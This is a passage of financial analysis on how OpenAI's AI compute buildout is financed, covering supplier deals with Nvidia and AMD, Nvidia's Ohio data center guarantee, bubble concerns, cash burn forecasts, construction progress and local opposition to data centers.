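Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in a November 2025 memo to analysts, saying it did not rely on vendor financing to grow revenue. Figures from a year later partly support that claim. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, estimated that the leading AI labs would account for about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI is only one of those labs. However, if the 15 percent excludes chips that cloud companies buy and then rent to the labs, Nvidia depends on the labs for a larger share of that revenue.

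AMD argues that the warrant brings in business it would not otherwise have had. Its executives expected more than $100 billion of new revenue over four years from OpenAI and customers who followed its lead, according to RTÉ. When AMD made the same offer to Meta in February 2026, an analyst asked why it was giving away equity if demand was so strong. According to Tom's Hardware, Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, defended such deals as good for shareholders because they guarantee a certain level of business. That is a reasonable answer for a company trying to catch up with Nvidia, but it amounts to conceding the critics' point that AMD is paying for some of the demand. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst quoted by Colliander, thinks the incentives explain part of AMD's sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia matters more.

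Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in November 2025 that she did not see the deals as circular and that OpenAI had spread its orders across more suppliers. Diversifying makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia but doesn't answer the objection, because several of the new suppliers offered financial help as well. The chipmaker Cerebras, for example, gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment.

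OpenAI's better reply comes from Altman, who says that revenue from users will pay for the chips. If he is right, the suppliers' money will have covered OpenAI's purchases only until that revenue arrived.

### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

Nvidia and OpenAI never completed the deal they had announced. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion, as part of a $110 billion funding round in which Amazon pledged $50 billion and SoftBank $30 billion. Huang said the following month that investing the full $100 billion was probably no longer an option.

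The new investment was ordinary equity, with no stages tied to gigawatts. It was still linked to sales, since OpenAI announced with the round that it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that is $175 billion of equipment. Measured by cash, the arrangement had become less circular, because Nvidia's $30 billion would cover 17 percent of the equipment, down from 29 percent under the earlier plan.

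*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion of financing for the chips. The agreement that Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 was smaller. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the campus in Pike County and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The campus will use only Nvidia's systems. Nvidia guarantees the first 4.25 gigawatts, measured by the power available to the computing equipment, and has an option on the remaining 3.75.

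Nvidia may never pay anything under its Ohio guarantee, although Bloomberg's report, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), began by saying that Nvidia had agreed to "spend" as much as $105 billion. Dina (2026) sets out the steps in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. The guarantee applies only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia then pays the difference between what the site is worth and a guaranteed minimum value, up to $105 billion in total. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays.

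The minimum value that Nvidia guarantees includes the cost of power and transmission as well as buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. The guaranteed value does not include the chips.

Most of the drop from $250 billion came from Nvidia covering only the first phase. That phase is 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts, and a proportionate share of $250 billion would have been about $133 billion, so Nvidia also cut its exposure per gigawatt by roughly a fifth. If Nvidia takes up the option on the same terms, its total exposure will be close to $200 billion.

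The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centers become ready, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Jon Peddie Research quoted Kress as saying that the exposure then falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

The guarantee changed the form of the circular financing more than it reduced it. Under the 2025 plan, Nvidia's cash would have gone to OpenAI and come back as chip sales. In Ohio, Nvidia backs the campus with its credit, so lenders can finance it more cheaply, and Nvidia gets a site that will take only its chips. Nvidia is also putting $1.5 billion into SB Energy, the campus's landlord, where SoftBank and OpenAI are already shareholders. This gives both OpenAI, the tenant, and Nvidia, its chip supplier, a stake in the landlord.

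Nvidia now has $31.5 billion of cash at stake, down from the $100 billion it planned in 2025, but it could lose up to $136.5 billion including the guarantee. It would probably have to pay on the guarantee when the AI market was weak. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, few companies would want a campus built for AI chips, and OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth very little. Nvidia might owe nothing if OpenAI instead lost to a rival, since the rival might well take over the lease.

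### The dispute over a government backstop

Nine months before the Ohio deal, OpenAI caused a political row by appearing to want a similar guarantee from the government. On November 5, 2025, Friar told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government for help with financing. She described the government's part as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Under such a guarantee, taxpayers cover the loss if the borrower fails. Friar said a guarantee lowers the cost of a loan and lets a company borrow more against the same equipment.

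Within hours she withdrew the remark on LinkedIn, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He wrote that America had at least five major AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

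A letter OpenAI had sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on October 27 then drew attention. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electrical grid. The company also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain.

In the letter, OpenAI sought loan guarantees for manufacturers, and Altman acknowledged in his post that the company had discussed guarantees for chip factories. Critics therefore went too far in treating the letter as proof that his denial was false on loan guarantees. The tax credit is harder to reconcile with the spirit of his post. At a capital cost of $40 billion per gigawatt, a 35 percent credit would be worth up to $14 billion per gigawatt, depending on how much of the spending qualified, and the company would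 keep it whether or not it got into financial trouble.

Despite the denials in 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, remained concerned that OpenAI and its partners could borrow so much that a later government would feel forced to rescue them. She wrote to the administration to ask about its plans, and in January 2026 she wrote to Altman.

### Who would lose if OpenAI could not pay

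OpenAI's shareholders would lose first. SoftBank is especially exposed because it took out a $40 billion short-term loan in March 2026, largely to pay for OpenAI shares. It also owns much of SB Energy, though Nvidia's guarantee would cover part of the losses in Ohio.

Oracle faces the most risk of the suppliers. Under its $300 billion agreement with OpenAI, it has to pay for the data centers and chips before OpenAI pays to use them. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. In February 2026 it said it would raise another $45 billion to $50 billion that year, by borrowing and issuing shares, to build capacity for OpenAI and other customers. It had also disclosed $248 billion of future leases, nearly all for data centers, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Those leases also serve other customers, but if OpenAI left after five years, or stopped paying sooner, Oracle would still owe the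 rent. It could rent the space and chips to someone else, perhaps at a much lower price.

In autumn 2025, banks arranged about $38 billion of loans to the owners of sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle would lease for OpenAI. The banks would lose money only if Oracle stopped paying as well as OpenAI, or if the owners could not refinance the loans. Oracle's size protects the banks, as Nvidia's protects the lenders in Ohio.

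Chips lose value much faster than buildings. The Ohio campus is due to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of them, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Nvidia has announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other investment firms to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. If that money pays for OpenAI's chips, much of the risk will pass to the investment firms' clients, who may include pension funds and insurers.

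AMD would come off fairly lightly. It would lose future sales, but it would not owe OpenAI any shares that had not vested.

Taxpayers are not committed to covering OpenAI's debts, but some public money is already linked to the project. Washington chose the $33 billion power plant planned for the Ohio campus as one of the first projects for Japan's $550 billion investment pledge, which Japanese state-backed lenders are helping to finance. Sacks's argument against a bailout is convincing if a single AI developer fails while its rivals are healthy. It is weaker if OpenAI's failure also damages Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia and their lenders, because a future administration would then be deciding whether to rescue much more than OpenAI.

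## The objection that the spending is a bubble

People who call the AI boom a bubble may mean that AI companies' shares cost too much, that the industry is building more data centers than customers will pay for, or that OpenAI can't pay for what it has ordered. Any of these can be true without the others. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value after the dot-com boom, but the company went on to dominate online retail. OpenAI could go bankrupt in a healthy AI industry if its customers left for Anthropic or Google.

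Altman agrees with part of this. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, which Roytburg (2025) describes in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, he said investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI". He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time and said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. These views are consistent. Investors in Britain's railways in the 1840s were right that railways would transform the country, but many lost money because they had paid too much. Altman did not concede that OpenAI was building too much. He said it already had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them.

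### Are AI shares too expensive?

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee argued in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp fall in share prices had grown. American shares were about as expensive relative to past earnings as at the peak of the dot-com boom. The five largest companies made up close to 30 percent of the S&P 500 index, so disappointment about AI would hurt the whole market. The committee added that prices looked less extreme relative to the profits investors expected, but this is reassuring only if companies earn those profits.

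Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, answered the dot-com comparison that month by saying that today's highly valued companies have earnings. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs calculated that shares in the biggest technology companies cost about half as much, relative to expected profits, as shares in the market leaders of the late 1990s. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, noted that AI investment had grown by less than 0.4 percent of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2 percent in the dot-com years. He expected a crash to hurt shareholders more than banks, because companies were paying mostly with their own cash. That argument has weakened since, because Oracle, SoftBank and the owners of OpenAI's sites have borrowed heavily.

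Powell's defense doesn't apply to OpenAI, because it has no profits. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. By December, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), it was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue, and had given investors more time to decide. Two investors thought it might have to go public at a lower price.

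A lower share price would make the buildout harder to fund. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI can raise $100 billion by selling about 8 percent of itself. At half that, it would have to sell 16 percent.

### Is the industry building too much?

JPMorgan analysts estimated in November 2025 that the AI industry would need about $650 billion of revenue every year, indefinitely, for investors to earn a 10 percent return on the AI spending expected through 2030. That is roughly $35 a month from every iPhone user. OpenAI forecasts $350 billion of revenue for itself in 2030, more than half of that total, so the industry could reach JPMorgan's figure if forecasts like OpenAI's come true but would otherwise fall far short.

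Chips were scarce for a long time, as AI companies could reply, but by late November 2026 there were signs of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden "overhang of supply". In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI* that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 29 percent, from $15.50 to about $11.

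Chip sales were still growing fast. AMD's data center revenue rose 97 percent in the third quarter, to $8.5 billion, as Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. But the fall in rents is better evidence, because rents reflect what users will pay the builders of data centers. Chip sales reflect what those builders are buying, so they would stay strong in an overbuilding industry until the building stopped.

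It is also only a few weeks old. Rents for one generation of chips usually fall as faster ones arrive, and Parekh thinks that restrictions on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips may have freed some chips for other customers. If the surplus lasts, OpenAI could rent extra capacity cheaply. But it would still have to pay the higher prices in its existing contracts, while rivals with fewer commitments could rent at the lower prices.

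### Can OpenAI pay?

HSBC's analysts made the most detailed early case that OpenAI couldn't pay for its plan. In November 2025 they estimated that the company would need another $207 billion by 2030, even if its revenue passed $200 billion that year. Four months later OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round, which would cover almost 60 percent of the gap.

OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach about $36 billion in 2026. The company also raised its forecast for 2030, from over $280 billion in February 2026 to $350 billion in a July presentation. Going from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years requires growth of 77 percent a year. OpenAI's growth in 2025 and projected growth in 2026 are well above that rate, but from a much smaller base.

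Doubts about this growth surfaced in April 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and that Friar, its finance chief, had warned colleagues that the company might struggle to fund future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous". Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the resulting fall in AI shares an overreaction (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*). He looked right for a while, as OpenAI grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

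OpenAI's annualized revenue then stalled at about $50 billion. At the end of November it was the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Insiders blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. According to Landymore, the $50 billion is partly a forecast, because OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

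OpenAI replied that it was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. Its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, and advertising was growing fast. Two flat months after a disappointing launch don't prove that demand has peaked, and a better model could restart growth.

They do make the forecast for 2027 much harder to reach. OpenAI expects revenue to triple that year, to about $105 billion. If it starts the year at an annualized $50 billion and grows at a steady pace, it has to end the year at an annualized $190 billion or so.

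### Cash burn

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and then expected to burn $25 billion over the whole year and $57 billion in 2027, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of figures OpenAI gave its shareholders. By December the forecasts were $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. The increase for 2026 is less alarming than it looks because the two-year total has barely moved, from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI seems to be mostly bringing spending forward rather than adding to it. The lower figure for 2027 presumably depends on revenue tripling, however.

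A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last about three years at the forecast pace.

Funding for the years after 2026 is less secure. In its July presentation, OpenAI projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow from 2026 through 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion for 2027 through 2030. That is about $100 billion more than OpenAI has, so it must raise at least that much even if everything goes to plan.

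If revenue grew by the same percentage each year, from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, it would total about $850 billion over the four years. A 20 percent shortfall, the same as in November, would cost OpenAI about $170 billion before any savings. Borrowing that much could be expensive, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. It's unproven that OpenAI can't pay, but its ability to do so depends on investors as well as customers.

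### Did OpenAI cut the plan by more than half?

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Beside the $1.4 trillion of the previous October, this looked like a cut of more than half. Several later figures make that doubtful:

| Amount | Date | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | October 2025 | About eight years | Announced commitments, as a "total cost of ownership" |
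| Up to $665 billion | End of 2025 | To 2030 | Purchases promised to cloud providers |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Compute |
| About $856 billion | July 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |
| About $750 billion | December 2026 | To the end of the decade | Compute commitments |

The $1.4 trillion covers about eight years, three more than the $600 billion. Spread evenly, it comes to $875 billion over five years, so the cut to $600 billion is about 30 percent. The real cut was probably smaller, because the 2025 deals put less of the spending in the early years.

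By July that cut had disappeared. The $856 billion in the presentation is almost the same as the five-year share of the original plan. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the July figure includes infrastructure and the February one may not, so part of the increase could be a change of definition. OpenAI had already promised cloud providers up to $665 billion before it announced the $600 billion target, which also suggests that the target left something out. The latest figure for those promises, $750 billion, comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

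So OpenAI does not appear to have halved its plan. But none of these totals has a public breakdown, which a firmer comparison would need.

Projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even with the higher compute bill. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI's rent for the Ohio campus, for example, will run well past 2030. The higher revenue forecast would also have reduced projected burn. Burn is therefore a poor measure of how much OpenAI owes, and most of the $665 billion did not appear on its balance sheet either.

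### Signed contracts and working data centers

OpenAI has signed contracts much faster than its partners have built data centers. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. It had added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days, including 2 from Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* describes the capacity as already reached. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) is clearer that OpenAI had signed contracts for it.

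OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in operation in 2025 and wants 30 by 2030, according to Mujtaba's *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030*. If the deadline is the end of 2030, capacity has to grow by 74 percent a year. That would mean about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 5.7 in 2027, 10 in 2028, 17 in 2029 and 30 in 2030. OpenAI would have to add nearly 13 gigawatts in 2030 alone, or more than one a month. If the deadline is the start of 2030, capacity has to double every year.

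It is unclear whether OpenAI was on course for 3.3 gigawatts in late 2026. The Abilene campus was working, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, but other sites were well behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company filings, found no computing power online at the site in Milam County, Texas, in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects that the site will be fully working by the end of 2028, and notes that this estimate is deliberately cautious. OpenAI's original schedule for Milam and Lordstown pointed to March 2027. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September 2026, and the projection in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* is for the last quarter of 2028.

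Announced gigawatts can also overstate computing power. SB Energy gives the Milam site's capacity as 1.2 gigawatts, but Epoch AI expects only 857 megawatts to reach the computing equipment. Cooling and other needs would use most of the rest.

### Did the first chips arrive?

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were all due to begin supplying OpenAI under their 2025 deals in the second half of 2026. By autumn, AMD had begun shipping the generation of chips covered by its deal, but it almost certainly had not delivered a full gigawatt. OpenAI's warrant starts vesting only once AMD delivers that gigawatt, and AMD did not expect vesting to start before 2027.

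A contract announced on November 16 supports this. Under it, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the first capacity should come online in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. TensorWave is the first specialist AI cloud company AMD and OpenAI have named as a provider under their deal, so other AMD capacity could be further along.

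In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, their chip for running models rather than training them. OpenAI says early tests show much better performance per watt than the best existing chips. *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the start of deployment. In early December, OpenAI was still in talks to put the chips in an SB Energy data center, according to The Information. That data center is presumably not the big Ohio campus, which will take only Nvidia's systems. Some chips may still go into another partner's buildings before the year ends, but a gigawatt of them by then looks very unlikely.

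Nvidia's first gigawatt is harder to judge because OpenAI and Nvidia never completed the deal for it. OpenAI already uses many Nvidia chips, including those at Abilene, under other agreements.

### Sites dropped and added

By April 2026 OpenAI had pulled back from three projects. A planned 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene did not go ahead, OpenAI paused its British project because of high energy costs, and it dropped a site in Norway. These projects were small compared with those OpenAI has added since, though critics could see the pullback as the start of a retreat.

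In July OpenAI announced a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) puts the cost at $30 billion, while *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026) puts it at $20 billion. Both estimates come to less than $10 billion per gigawatt, so they probably leave out the chips. In August OpenAI leased the Ohio campus, which Deutscher describes as a 10-gigawatt site, with about 8 gigawatts for computing equipment.

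With TensorWave, the additions come to nearly 12 gigawatts. If none of this overlaps with the 10 gigawatts OpenAI had signed by April, it has arranged about 22 of the 30 it wants. The main difficulty has shifted from finding sites to building them, which partners have to do on time, with enough electricity, and in places where many residents don't want them.

### Power supply and local opposition

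A bubble could also harm households that own no AI shares by raising their electricity bills. A utility may have to build power lines and plants for a large data center, and if the developer cancels, the remaining customers can be left to pay for them.

The local benefits can look small by comparison. The Georgia campus should create 400 permanent jobs, or one for every 8 megawatts. OpenAI has a stronger case on water use. The Abilene site recirculates its cooling water through sealed pipes, and OpenAI expects the finished cooling system to use about as much water each year as four average households, after an initial fill equal to two Olympic pools per building. This estimate excludes any water used to generate the site's electricity.

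In the November 2026 elections, voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit or scale back AI infrastructure, and Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction. Two days later, OpenAI published the pledges described in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The company repeated a January promise to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It promised financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project, and said its data centers would draw less power when grid demand is high. It also pledged to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials and to publish construction plans and noise projections before work begins.

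The guarantees against cancellation address one of the best objections to large data centers, and using less power at peak times could let a utility connect a site sooner. But the pledge to cover power costs applies to future American campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). Oracle, SB Energy and other partners own or run many of the sites in the 30-gigawatt plan, so the pledge may not cover them. OpenAI has asked lawmakers to make every developer pay its own electricity costs, a requirement that would also cover the partners' sites.
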